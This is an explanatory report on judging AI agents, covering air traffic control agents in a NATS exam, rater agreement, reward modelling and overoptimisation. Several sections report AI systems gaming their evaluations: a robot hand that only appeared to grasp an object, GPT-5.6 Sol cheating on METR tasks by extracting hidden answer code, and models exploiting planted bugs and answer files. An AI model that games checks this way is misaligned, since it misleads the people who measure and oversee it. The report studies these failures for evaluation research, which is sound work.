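| Hawk, January | None | All four |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon got full marks for coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit a constraint that every plan must meet. An optimiser can be held to an exit level because developers can specify it exactly, but good technique is harder to specify. Falcon tended to choose highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. Hawk scored higher than Falcon for controlling in January, though not well enough to pass, and Carvell and colleagues credit its higher score to the experts behind its rules.

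Hawk's developers used the assessor's written comments to correct a specific fault. In January the assessor found that three aircraft in two of the exercises had not reached their exit levels. One missed by so much that it affected two other sectors above, and the assessor noted that Hawk had not tried to make it circle until it reached its exit level. The developers changed Hawk to give more priority to reaching exit levels, and in August every aircraft reached its level.

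On planning, the January assessor wrote that Hawk seemed to know about conflicting traffic, but that its short-term plans did not always account for the wider situation. The developers then changed Hawk to identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position in advance. In August the assessor saw Hawk position aircraft early for climbs and descents, and hold aircraft at safe initial levels until higher ones were clear. The developers could not have known to make either change from a grade of "unsatisfactory" alone.

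The August result may somewhat overstate Hawk's ability. The study refers to a single set of three exam exercises, so Hawk apparently took the same ones twice, and before the second attempt its developers had read detailed comments on what went wrong in the first. The changes they describe are general, but new exercises would better show whether the improvement carries over. Three runs are also a small sample of an agent's possible behavior.

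In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control providers, Richard Cannon of NATS gave a different explanation for one of the January failures. The team had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. Cannon said that the agent struggled with long-term planning and teamwork as a result, and he blamed a lack of processing power rather than the agent's method. He did not name the agent. It is more likely to be Falcon, since Hawk plans only one clearance at a time, but Falcon's coordination was graded satisfactory, which is hard to reconcile with poor teamwork.

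Limited processing power might explain a weak grade for planning. It is a less convincing explanation for safety, because a faster computer would still search for the plan that scores highest on its formula. Unless the formula penalised clearances that depend on the pilot responding promptly, a faster computer might only find more efficient versions of the direct climb.

### How closely the instructors agreed

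If instructors often disagreed about the same performance, an agent's grade would depend on who scored it. Carvell and colleagues measured *inter-rater agreement*, which is how closely independent assessors agree. They used BluebirdDT to replay 19 runs of about 30 minutes each, some by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven college instructors scored each run independently.

They report two statistics. *Spearman's rho* compares two instructors by the order in which they rank the runs. If d is the difference between the two ranks given to a run, and n is the number of runs, then without ties

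ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rho is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Its mean across pairs of instructors was 0.59. For example, if one instructor ranks five runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 5, 3, 4, the squared differences add up to 8, so rho is 0.60. These two instructors agree that the first two runs were better than the other three, but they order 3 of the 10 possible pairs differently.

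*Kendall's W* looks at all the instructors together. It adds up the ranks that each run received and measures how widely these totals vary. If seven instructors ranked 19 runs identically, the best run would total 7 and the worst 133. If they ranked at random, most totals would be somewhere around 70. With m instructors, and S as the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total,

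W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.64. If the seven instructors had ranked at random, W would have averaged about 0.14, so 0.14 is a better baseline than zero.

The mean rho and W are not independent evidence, because either could nearly be calculated from the other. When all m instructors rank every run, the mean rho equals (mW − 1)/(m − 1), which is 0.58 for seven instructors and a W of 0.64.

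"Moderate" would describe the agreement better than "strong", the word Carvell and colleagues use. They shuffled the scores many times and found clearly higher agreement in the real scores than in the shuffled ones. This shows that the instructors were responding to something in the performances, but not that their agreement was strong.

They base the word on a different comparison, between each instructor's score and the most common score for the same performance. Most scores were close to it, but some agreement is guaranteed because the most common score is the one the most instructors gave. The scale also has only four grades, which leaves little room for large differences.

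Rankings also don't reflect how strict an instructor is. If one instructor always graded a level lower than another, their rho would still be 1, although the stricter one might fail a candidate the other would pass. Carvell and colleagues also calculated the intraclass correlation for agreement, which takes strictness into account. They say it gave similar results but do not report the figure.

Averaging ratings from more instructors also makes them more reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates this effect, the average of seven instructors whose ratings correlate at 0.59 would have a reliability of about 0.91. In the exam itself, one instructor watched each run. The certified assessor then compared three reports, which should help, but the study did not test whether two assessors would reach the same final verdict.

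The instructors scored agents about as consistently as human trainees, so they do not seem to have found the agents harder to grade. This supports using instructors here, but they could still share a bias against unfamiliar techniques, which agreement between their scores cannot reveal.

### Checking the simulator

The exercises contain conflicts that NATS designed by hand. If BluebirdDT moved an aircraft differently from the college's simulator, it could remove a conflict or create a new one. To check for this, Carvell and colleagues gave BluebirdDT the clearances and starting conditions recorded in trainees' exercises at the college between November 2024 and June 2025, then compared the resulting paths with the recorded ones.

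| Exercise | Simulations | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error | Aircraft within limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.25 miles | 10 feet | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.26 miles | 32 feet | 97.9% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.17 miles | 37 feet | 92.1% |

The limits were 2.5 miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the separation standard. Instructors had suggested them because they thought errors within these limits were unlikely to change the conflicts. The limits alone would not rule out a change, since two aircraft each 2.5 miles off in opposite directions could use up the full 5 miles between them. But the average errors were far smaller than the limits, and the researchers checked by hand every aircraft that exceeded a limit.

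These checks show that BluebirdDT reproduces the college's simulator well, but they don't show that either one reproduces real flight. The clearances also came from trainees. An optimiser may issue sequences of clearances that no trainee would, and a simulator that is accurate for ordinary behaviour can be wrong for unusual behaviour. The comparison left out aircraft that had received types of clearance the agents do not use.

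For real airspace, the project's publications differ on how far the simulator has been checked. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes BluebirdDT as "quantitatively assured". In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) list the evidence that would show the simulator is accurate enough for its intended uses, but state that they do not yet claim to have shown this. Their statement is safer to rely on because their study is specifically about what such a claim would require.

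### NATS as examiner and author

Six of the ten people who wrote the exam study work for NATS, including the manager of its initial training. NATS also helped fund the project, runs the college and owns the exercises. It keeps the exercises private because it treats them as proprietary, so other researchers can't repeat the exam or try their own agents on it.

NATS would benefit from a good result, but the study reports that both of the project's agents failed, which is some evidence that the assessors were not lenient. A bigger problem is that readers have to take the assessors' comments on trust, because they cannot see the six situations in which Hawk failed to ensure separation or judge whether the alternatives were better. The team plans to release a comparable sector and a set of exercises as open source, which would let outsiders check this kind of judgement.

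### Turning comments into a reward

Carvell and colleagues plan to write numerical measures and reward functions based on what the assessors found. They would build agents that optimise these measures, show the resulting behaviour to experts, and revise the measures when the experts object. Instructors would then judge how an agent behaves when it optimises a formula, which is easier than guessing that behaviour from the formula alone.

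The project also has an RL agent, whose reward gives an idea of what such a formula might look like. It is the subject of Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*. They criticise an earlier RL study for penalising only losses of separation, because this allows decisions that controllers would consider extremely unsafe. Their own safety reward depends on what will happen if nobody gives another instruction. For two aircraft less than 150 miles apart, it is

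r = (d/150 − 1) × e^(−(s/5)²)

where d is the distance between the aircraft now and s is the closest they are predicted to come. If they are 50 miles apart and on course to collide, r is −0.67. If they will pass 5 miles apart, it is −0.25, and if they will pass 10 miles apart, −0.01. A penalty for losses alone would be zero in all three cases, since the aircraft are still far apart.

This comes closer to what the assessors wanted, but it still uses a single prediction of where the aircraft will go. A plan that depends on the pilot responding promptly could avoid most of the penalty. The collision avoidance tests also kept both aircraft at 30,000 feet, so the agent never had to handle a climb like B's.

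A second part of the reward discourages frequent instructions. Without it, an agent that was only steering two aircraft along their routes gave an average of 113 instructions per half hour. With it, the average fell to 14.5. The penalty is largest just after an instruction and fades over the following minute, so the agent learned to give instructions in bursts, such as seven 10-degree turns in a row. The researchers merged each burst into one clearance, such as a single 70-degree turn, which halved the remaining number of instructions.

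When the agent also had to keep the two aircraft apart, it lost separation in one of 100 test episodes. A version that chose directly from 37 possible actions lost separation in nine. The better agent gave an average of 81 instructions per episode, or about 40 for each aircraft, although its reward offered a bonus for staying below 30. One loss of separation in 100 half-hour episodes with only two aircraft would be a poor record for a controller. Hawk and Falcon had none in their exams, but the traffic was different, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

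No exam result for this agent appears to have been published. The case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* states that the agent has completed Machine Basic Training. But the case study is built around what it calls a plausible near-future scenario, and it later raises the question of whether the agent should be assessed this way at all. The statement is therefore better read as part of the scenario than as an exam result.

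Another Bluebird agent, Mallard, deals with late pilots and changing winds more directly. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rule-based planner designed for airspace with fixed, parallel lanes. Before Mallard commits to a plan, it simulates the next hour of traffic several times: as expected, with different winds, with slow pilots, and with a 15-minute radio failure during which every aircraft continues on its last clearance. It rejects the plan if aircraft lose separation in any of these simulations. If one of the simulated pilots were as slow as the one in the last row of the table, Mallard would reject B's direct climb.

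The method covers only the delays and winds its designers choose to simulate. Mallard has not yet taken the exam, but it has resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, and controllers who walked through its plans found them similar to their own reasoning.

Procter and colleagues had controllers comment aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon, with a display of the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision. The controllers often judged that both agents fell short of good controlling. Some of their complaints were about too much caution, so a reward that simply penalised risk more heavily would not satisfy them. Hawk treated one aircraft as a risk because a faster one behind it was catching up, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots. At that rate, a gap of 10 miles would take 25 minutes to shrink to 5. In another case, Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have gone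 back to its own navigation, which the controllers called "over controlling".

The controllers found Hawk easier to follow than Falcon, whose display also showed complete plans for many aircraft at once. This matters for the plan to refine rewards using experts' comments, because an expert who can't tell what an optimiser's actions are meant to achieve may only be able to say that the result looks wrong.

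The partners also want to test an agent on live traffic. Aerospace America reported plans for a 2026 experiment in which an agent would receive real-time aircraft positions and flight paths, but the project does not appear to have published a result. Keane and colleagues call the experiment a shadow trial and say the simulator's live data connection will be one-way, so real aircraft would continue to follow the human controller's clearances whatever the agent proposed. Assessors could judge each proposed clearance, but they would need the simulator to find out what would have happened if aircraft had followed it.

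## Where expert review fails and what numbers add

The instructors who examined Hawk and Falcon could see every aircraft's position and level on a display. Reviewers sometimes see less, and an agent trained on their approval can then learn behavior that only looks right.

### A hand in front of the camera

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind ran into this problem while training agents on people's choices instead of a written reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. Software fits a reward function to many such choices, and the agent learns to maximise it.

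OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The robot could learn this without knowing anything about the evaluators. If some of its early movements happened to look like a grasp and people preferred those clips, training would have made such movements more common.

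The trick works because a single camera records the direction of an object but not its distance. A point X centimetres to one side of the camera's axis and Z centimetres away appears in the picture at a position proportional to X/Z. A hand 6 cm to the side and 60 cm away therefore appears in the same place as an object 10 cm to the side and 100 cm away, although the hand is 40 cm closer to the camera. A second camera at the side, a contact sensor or a test of whether the robot could lift the object would have revealed the gap. OpenAI kept the single view and added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

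OpenAI does not say who these evaluators were, but the method was meant for people without expertise. In most of the simulated robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues report, the judges were contractors who did not know the environments. They had read one or two sentences about the task and took three to five seconds per choice. The researchers judged the remaining tasks. The gripper case is therefore weak evidence of how a robotics engineer would have done. An engineer might have asked for a second view sooner, but the same two-second clip would have given them little more information.

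Some faults do not show on video. The usual reward functions for these robot tasks penalise large torques, strong twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties because a person watching a clip cannot see torque. Clips can also be too short to make sense of. In the Atari game Qbert, an agent trained on human choices never learned to get past the first level, and the researchers suspect short clips of the game are confusing.

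### Bias towards familiar technique

Experts can also reject safe behaviour because they would have done it differently. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, measured this with 16 experienced air traffic controllers. Each first resolved the same simulated conflict several times without knowing it was a repeat. In a later session, the simulator suggested solutions that the controllers believed came from automation. Half were replays of the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest were a colleague's different but also workable and safe solution to the same conflict.

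The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. Both kinds were safe, so safety cannot explain the gap of 18 percentage points. But the controllers were told that every suggestion would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, and were encouraged to look for solutions they preferred, so rejecting a suggestion did not mean calling it unsafe. An examiner who has to decide whether a clearance is safe might be less biased than these figures suggest.

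The controllers also rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. They may have been inconsistent from one session to the next, or reluctant to take advice from anyone. Workload affected acceptance about as much as familiarity did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in complex traffic and 57.0% in simpler traffic. Westin thinks time pressure may have kept them from evaluating the suggestions fully. If so, a controller supervising an agent would check it least carefully when the traffic is most complex.

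Two follow-up papers investigated the cause of the self-rejections, using five experienced controllers and nine trainees. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn told the experienced group that some suggestions came from a controller and others from automation. These controllers favoured the human source in a questionnaire but showed no such preference in the simulations. Full data came from only four people, so this result is largely inconclusive.

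The other paper, *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015), examined how all 14 participants resolved the same conflict four times. Eight of them moved one aircraft in two of the attempts and the other aircraft in the remaining two. Many were more consistent in the resulting pattern, such as which aircraft passed behind the other. But the participants did not agree with one another on how to solve the conflict. An assessor who expected one particular solution would therefore mark down qualified colleagues as well as agents.

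Controllers sometimes prefer unfamiliar solutions to ones like their own. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues gave 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden suggestions from a reinforcement learning (RL) model whose reward favoured keeping aircraft apart and detours short. The controllers also received suggestions modelled on their own past solutions and on those of the group. In one Italian scenario, they agreed with the RL model more than with the suggestions modelled on themselves, but the reverse was true in one Swedish scenario.

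In the Italian scenario, the RL model acted early, with a target separation of 6.6 nautical miles, while in the Swedish one it acted much later, with a target of 10.5 miles, about twice the required separation. When the Swedish suggestion came with a full explanation, the controllers tended to reduce the distance. This looks reasonable, since a wider gap usually means a longer detour. Personal preference also played a part, as controllers in both countries who usually left a margin closer to the model's mostly responded to it more favourably.

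### Objections that proved wrong and right

When experts reject an agent's action in safety-critical work, nobody carries it out, so it is hard to find a case where the rejected action later proved good. In the board game Go, experts comment on a move after the agent has played it, so they can see how it turns out. When AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, the professional player commentating on the English broadcast called it very strange, and his co-presenter thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

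Robert Feldt, by contrast, was right to distrust his aircraft-braking programs, whose nearly perfect scores came from an overflow in the simulator.

The objection that Falcon had not ensured separation falls in between. No aircraft lost separation, so the outcome did not prove the assessor right. But ensured separation should hold without further instructions, so anyone with the simulator can test the objection by stopping the instructions and letting the traffic continue under different winds and pilot delays. The lower grades for Falcon's controlling technique are more open to doubt. Carvell and colleagues call Hawk's techniques more "naturally recognisable", but a technique can be hard to recognise without being unsafe.

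### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, and his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied people who use it well, such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They warned that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

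In one story, a doctor in the early twentieth century seemed able to tell which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them, so all his feedback seemed to confirm his skill.

Air traffic controllers meet the two conditions for much of their work. When they turn an aircraft, they see within minutes whether the gap between it and other traffic has opened. Intensive-care doctors choosing a dose for sepsis meet them less well. They may not learn for days whether the patient will survive, many other things affect the outcome, and they never see what another dose would have done.

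Even controllers get little feedback on the worst failures, since most will never see a collision. For these failures, they rely on rules the profession has drawn from past accidents and near misses. This is one reason to give more weight to an assessor who can name the rule an agent broke than to one who only feels uneasy.

Judging an agent also differs from judging a trainee. An instructor knows from experience that a trainee who handles a difficult crossing will probably manage an easy one, but the same inference may not hold for an agent. PlanT 2.0 drove around roadworks correctly but did not react to the same warning sign when the cones were missing. An instructor who had watched only the first manoeuvre could reasonably, but wrongly, have expected the agent to react to the sign alone.

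### Simple formulas and expert predictions

In many fields, simple formulas predict outcomes at least as well as experts do. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies that compared the two in predicting health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6 to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equal. Experienced experts did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones.

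Part of the explanation is that a formula always gives the same answer for the same data, whereas Westin's controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions. People also struggle to weight each piece of information correctly, which a formula fitted to past outcomes does automatically.

This evidence supports using formulas to predict outcomes, but it does not show that a formula stays accurate once someone optimises against it. Suppose missed appointments predict which patients will relapse, and a clinic uses them to decide whom to call. If an insurer then pays the clinic to reduce missed appointments, the clinic can schedule fewer appointments. Patients miss fewer appointments but are no healthier, so the formula underestimates their risk.

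Patients in a prediction study usually have no reason to adapt their behaviour to the formula, but an agent's training adapts its policy to the formula. Kahneman and Klein list stable conditions as one requirement for relying on a formula, and training an agent on the formula changes the conditions.

These studies also needed a recorded outcome, such as a relapse, to check the predictions against. Good driving and sound air traffic control have no such record. Someone had also already decided which information the formula should use. Experts often help most with that decision, for example by pointing out that a clearance depends on a quick response from the pilot.

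Expert approval can also become unreliable when an agent is trained to win it, as happened with the gripper. The instructors' verdict on Falcon is more trustworthy in this respect because Falcon was not trained on their approval. If developers turn the instructors' comments into a reward, they will need new exercises, and preferably new assessors, to tell whether the agent has improved or has only learned what the instructors looked for.

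### Three clean runs

Falcon completed its three exam exercises without a loss of separation. To see how much this shows, suppose an agent loses separation in a fraction p of exercises, and that one exercise does not affect another. The probability of n clean exercises in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

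The bound for three exercises is 63%. An agent that lost separation in 60% of exercises would have a 6.4% chance of completing three without a loss. When n is large, the formula simplifies to about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

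The bound is the highest failure rate that is still plausible after the clean runs, and the actual rate may be far lower.

A tester therefore needs about 300,000 exercises without a failure to show that an agent fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000. At half an hour each, that is 150,000 hours of traffic, or 17 years without a break. An instructor who watched for 1,700 hours a year would need almost 90 years to see them all. If the agent fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 474,000 exercises to support the same claim.

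Computers can run that many simulations in parallel, but the bound then applies only to the simulator and the kinds of traffic it generates. The test exercises must also be a random sample of the traffic the agent will face, which the three hand-designed exam exercises were not. Strictly, the count restarts whenever developers change the agent. Software can count only the failures it can recognise, such as a loss of separation.

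An assessor can help with rare failures by finding what leads to them, because the warning signs are usually much more common than the accidents. Hawk's assessor found six failures to ensure separation in three exercises, an average of two per exercise. Suppose a late response from a pilot turns one in 1,000 of these into an actual loss of separation, a figure invented for illustration. Hawk would then lose separation about once in 500 exercises, so a tester who counted only losses would need about 500 exercises on average to see the first one. The assessor noticed the danger in an hour and a half of simulated traffic. The real figure would have to come from records of how quickly pilots respond.

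### One model, three estimates

A test score can depend heavily on a judgement about which runs to count. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, published an example in June 2026 from its evaluation of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR summarises results as a *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

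GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software setup. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate changed greatly depending on how the runs with cheating were treated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
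|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It solves four properly, cheats on three and fails the other three. Its success rate is 4 out of 10 if cheating counts as failure, 4 out of 7 if the tester discards those runs, and 7 out of 10 if cheating counts as success. Only the first rate is below 50%, so only the first puts the time horizon under eight hours.

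METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This makes sense if the question is whether the model did the job, but it may understate what the model could have done honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets past the test's checks. That could matter to someone studying security, but it is weak evidence of skill in software engineering.

Discarding the runs in which a model cheated biases the score if the model cheats mainly on the hardest tasks. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found that most of the language models they tested on three puzzle games cheated more as the puzzles got harder. In METR's test, discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a capable model. According to The Decoder, only five of the test's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more.

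METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI supplied those benchmark results and had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

If METR missed any cheating, all three estimates also count it as success. METR adds that it might worry more about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

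### From kinds of failure to rates

Experts are best at finding kinds of failure, including ones nobody had thought to measure. They can explain why a clearance is dangerous or what information is missing from a video. Numbers show how often a known kind of failure occurs and whether one agent produces it more often than another.

Roth and colleagues show a way to measure how often a known kind of failure occurs. They planted opportunities to cheat, such as a hidden file containing the answer, in text-based games and wrote software that records each time a model uses one. Across 12 language models and four kinds of cheating, models cheated in an average of 17.2% of runs, each a series of three games. The rate depended strongly on the kind of cheating. For example, GPT-5.4 mini never opened the hidden answer file but exploited a planted programming bug in 40% of runs.

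Claude Sonnet 4.6 never read its opponent's secret instructions, but a rate of zero needs the same caution here as in the air traffic exam. The other models' percentages suggest about 35 runs each. If so, the 95% upper bound on Sonnet's rate is still 8%. The software also detects only the cheats the researchers planted, so a model that cheated in some other way would be counted as honest.

Developers can combine the two methods in the following order.

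1. Before training, experts write down which outcomes are unacceptable and which information a reviewer needs to see them. For the gripper this would have included a side view.
2. After training, experts watch a small and varied set of runs without knowing the scores. The set should include some human performances, as in the instructors' agreement study, and the runs with the highest scores, where gaming is most likely. For each objection, the experts name the danger and suggest a test that could prove them wrong.
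3. Developers carry out those tests. They drop objections that turn out to be matters of taste and write software to detect the failures that remain. They check the software on runs that experts have labelled but that played no part in writing it.
4. The software searches a large number of new runs. Developers report the number of runs as well as the rate, give an upper bound where they found no failures, and show how the result changes if disputed runs count differently.
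5. Experts review a random sample of the runs in which the software found nothing wrong. If they watch 100 and have no objections, up to 3% of such runs could still contain something they would object to. If they find a new kind of failure, developers return to the third step.

After any retraining, developers repeat the process from the second step with exercises the agent has not seen. Experts spend the most time on the fifth step, since 100 half-hour runs would take an instructor 50 hours.

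## Models trained to imitate expert judgement

Fifty hours of an instructor's time may be affordable for a final check, but training needs far more judgements than an instructor could make in that time. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) prices an expert's time at $120 an hour for reviewing an AI agent's security tests, and its cost comparison implies that reviewing each test takes about 47 minutes and costs about $94. At that rate, a million judgements would cost $94 million.

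Developers collect a limited number of expert judgements, train a model to predict them, and use the model to make the rest. If the model supplies the reward during the agent's training, researchers call it a *reward model*. Other developers use a language model as a *judge*, which reads a record of what an agent did and returns a verdict.

### From choices to a reward

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on people's choices between pairs of clips. The usual way to turn such choices into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each behaviour a score r and assumes that the probability of a preference depends only on the gap between two scores:

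P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that an expert prefers A is 50%. If experts prefer A 80% of the time, then e raised to the gap between the scores equals 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the gap is ln 4, about 1.39.

In practice a neural network takes in a behaviour and outputs its score. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) sets out, training adjusts the network to minimise the average of

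−ln P(the choice the expert made)

For the pair with the 80% preference, this average is 0.69 if the gap is 0, 0.50 if it is 1.39 and 0.65 if it is 3. A gap that is too wide can give almost as high an average as no gap, because the network assigned a very low probability to the other 20% of choices, and these raise the average sharply. The trained network can score behaviour that no expert has seen.

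The formula also predicts the results of comparisons nobody made. If experts prefer B to C 80% of the time as well, the gap between A and C is 2.77, and the formula predicts that experts would choose A over C 94% of the time.

However, the gap measures how consistently people choose, not how much the choice matters. Suppose 99% of choices favour a smooth stop over a jerky one, and 99% favour a jerky stop over a collision. Both gaps are 4.6, so the scores could be 0 for the smooth stop, −4.6 for the jerky one and −9.2 for the collision. An agent trained on these scores would be indifferent between a certain jerky stop and a coin toss between a smooth stop and a collision. Comparing smooth stops with collisions would not correct this, because the model already predicts that people will almost always choose the smooth stop. Experts would have to compare the certain jerky stop with the coin toss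 directly.

An 80% preference for A may mean that every expert found the choice difficult, or that one in five noticed a danger the others missed. The fitted gap in scores is the same in both cases, and an agent that maximises the score will choose A every time.

A reward model is therefore a proxy for experts' choices, which are a proxy for good work. An agent can exploit what evaluators cannot see, as the robot hand did when it seemed to grasp an object. An agent trained on a reward model can also exploit the model's errors, scoring well with behaviour that any evaluator would have rejected.

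### Past the peak

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled pairs of answers from a language model, and the researchers trained proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised the language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages ln(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's choices. If a policy used to take an action half the time and now always takes it, the divergence for that decision is ln 2, or 0.69. Write d for the square root of the divergence. Under RL, the gain in gold score follows

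R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the size of the proxy model and the amount of data it learned from. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.5 for β, the gains are as follows.

| KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 25 | 0.98 |
| 55 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It falls to zero when d is e times as large, where the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, whatever the values of α and β. The proxy's score can keep rising throughout, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees no reason to stop.

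Larger language models gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same. A penalty on KL divergence let a policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance, but it did not measurably improve the gold score there. The gold scores also came from a model, so the experiment shows what happens when one network imitates another. Human experts are less consistent, and the peak may come earlier when a network imitates them.

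Some methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

More recent work treats the problem as outdated data, because the comparisons describe the old policy's behaviour but the reward model has to score the new policy's. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) repeatedly retrains the reward model during optimisation, giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the policy does now. The method needs no new labels and produced better policies than standard methods on summarising and chatbot tasks.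 Like the estimates from patient records, it relies on importance weighting, so it can't make up for behaviour missing from the old data.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the position of the peak must depend on how many comparisons the proxy was trained on. It examines how far a developer should let the policy move for a given number of comparisons, which a developer with a fixed budget for experts needs to know.

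### One annotator's preferences

Researchers have also built models to judge skilled work. One was built to address a weakness in EPDMS, the revised NAVSIM score, which gives the recorded human drivers an average of only 0.90 in the benchmark's test scenes. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined scenes where the drivers had lost points and found that many had edged out of their lane to pass a stopped vehicle or slowed down for good reason.

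One model reads images and text to choose the better of two four-second driving plans. It receives three camera views, a map showing both plans, the car's speed and acceleration, and the plans' subscores for progress and lane keeping. Each pair consists of the human driver's path and an alternative from a fixed set. One of the researchers who trained it labelled all 1,166 test pairs, after discarding those that were too ambiguous.

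| Method | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| GPT-5, without further training | 55.2% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |

EPDMS did worse than chance partly because of how the researchers chose the pairs. In 503 of them, the alternative made more progress and both plans had perfect scores on everything else, so EPDMS necessarily scored the alternative higher.

The annotator preferred the human driver's path in 912 pairs (78.2%), so always choosing the human path would have beaten DriveCritic. DriveCritic may therefore have partly learned to recognise human paths, which wouldn't help it compare two agents. Its training labels encouraged this, because Song and colleagues assumed that the human path was better in pairs that traded lane keeping against progress. GPT-5 labelled the other pairs, following instructions based on the annotator's guidelines. It had matched the annotator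 82% of the time on test data. Since every pair contains a human path, the test doesn't measure how well DriveCritic would compare two machine-generated plans.

The researchers did not measure whether a second expert would have chosen the same plans. They also note that the judge sees only a single moment, which can cause errors when a traffic light is about to change.

### Yes-or-no questions

Caldwell and colleagues asked for narrower judgements. Their judge reviews penetration tests, in which someone attacks a computer network with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A good tester must reach the objective, stay within the agreed scope and avoid disrupting the network. Experienced testers helped turn these requirements into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent left a forbidden machine alone.

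An agent based on GPT-4.1 carried out three tests on a practice network, averaging 138 tool calls each. Human experts answered every question for each test, and 13 language models then did the same. The researchers compared the answers by F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. A perfect score is 1, and random answers scored 0.49. The table shows four of the judges.

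| Judge | All questions | Objectives | Operational security | Thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

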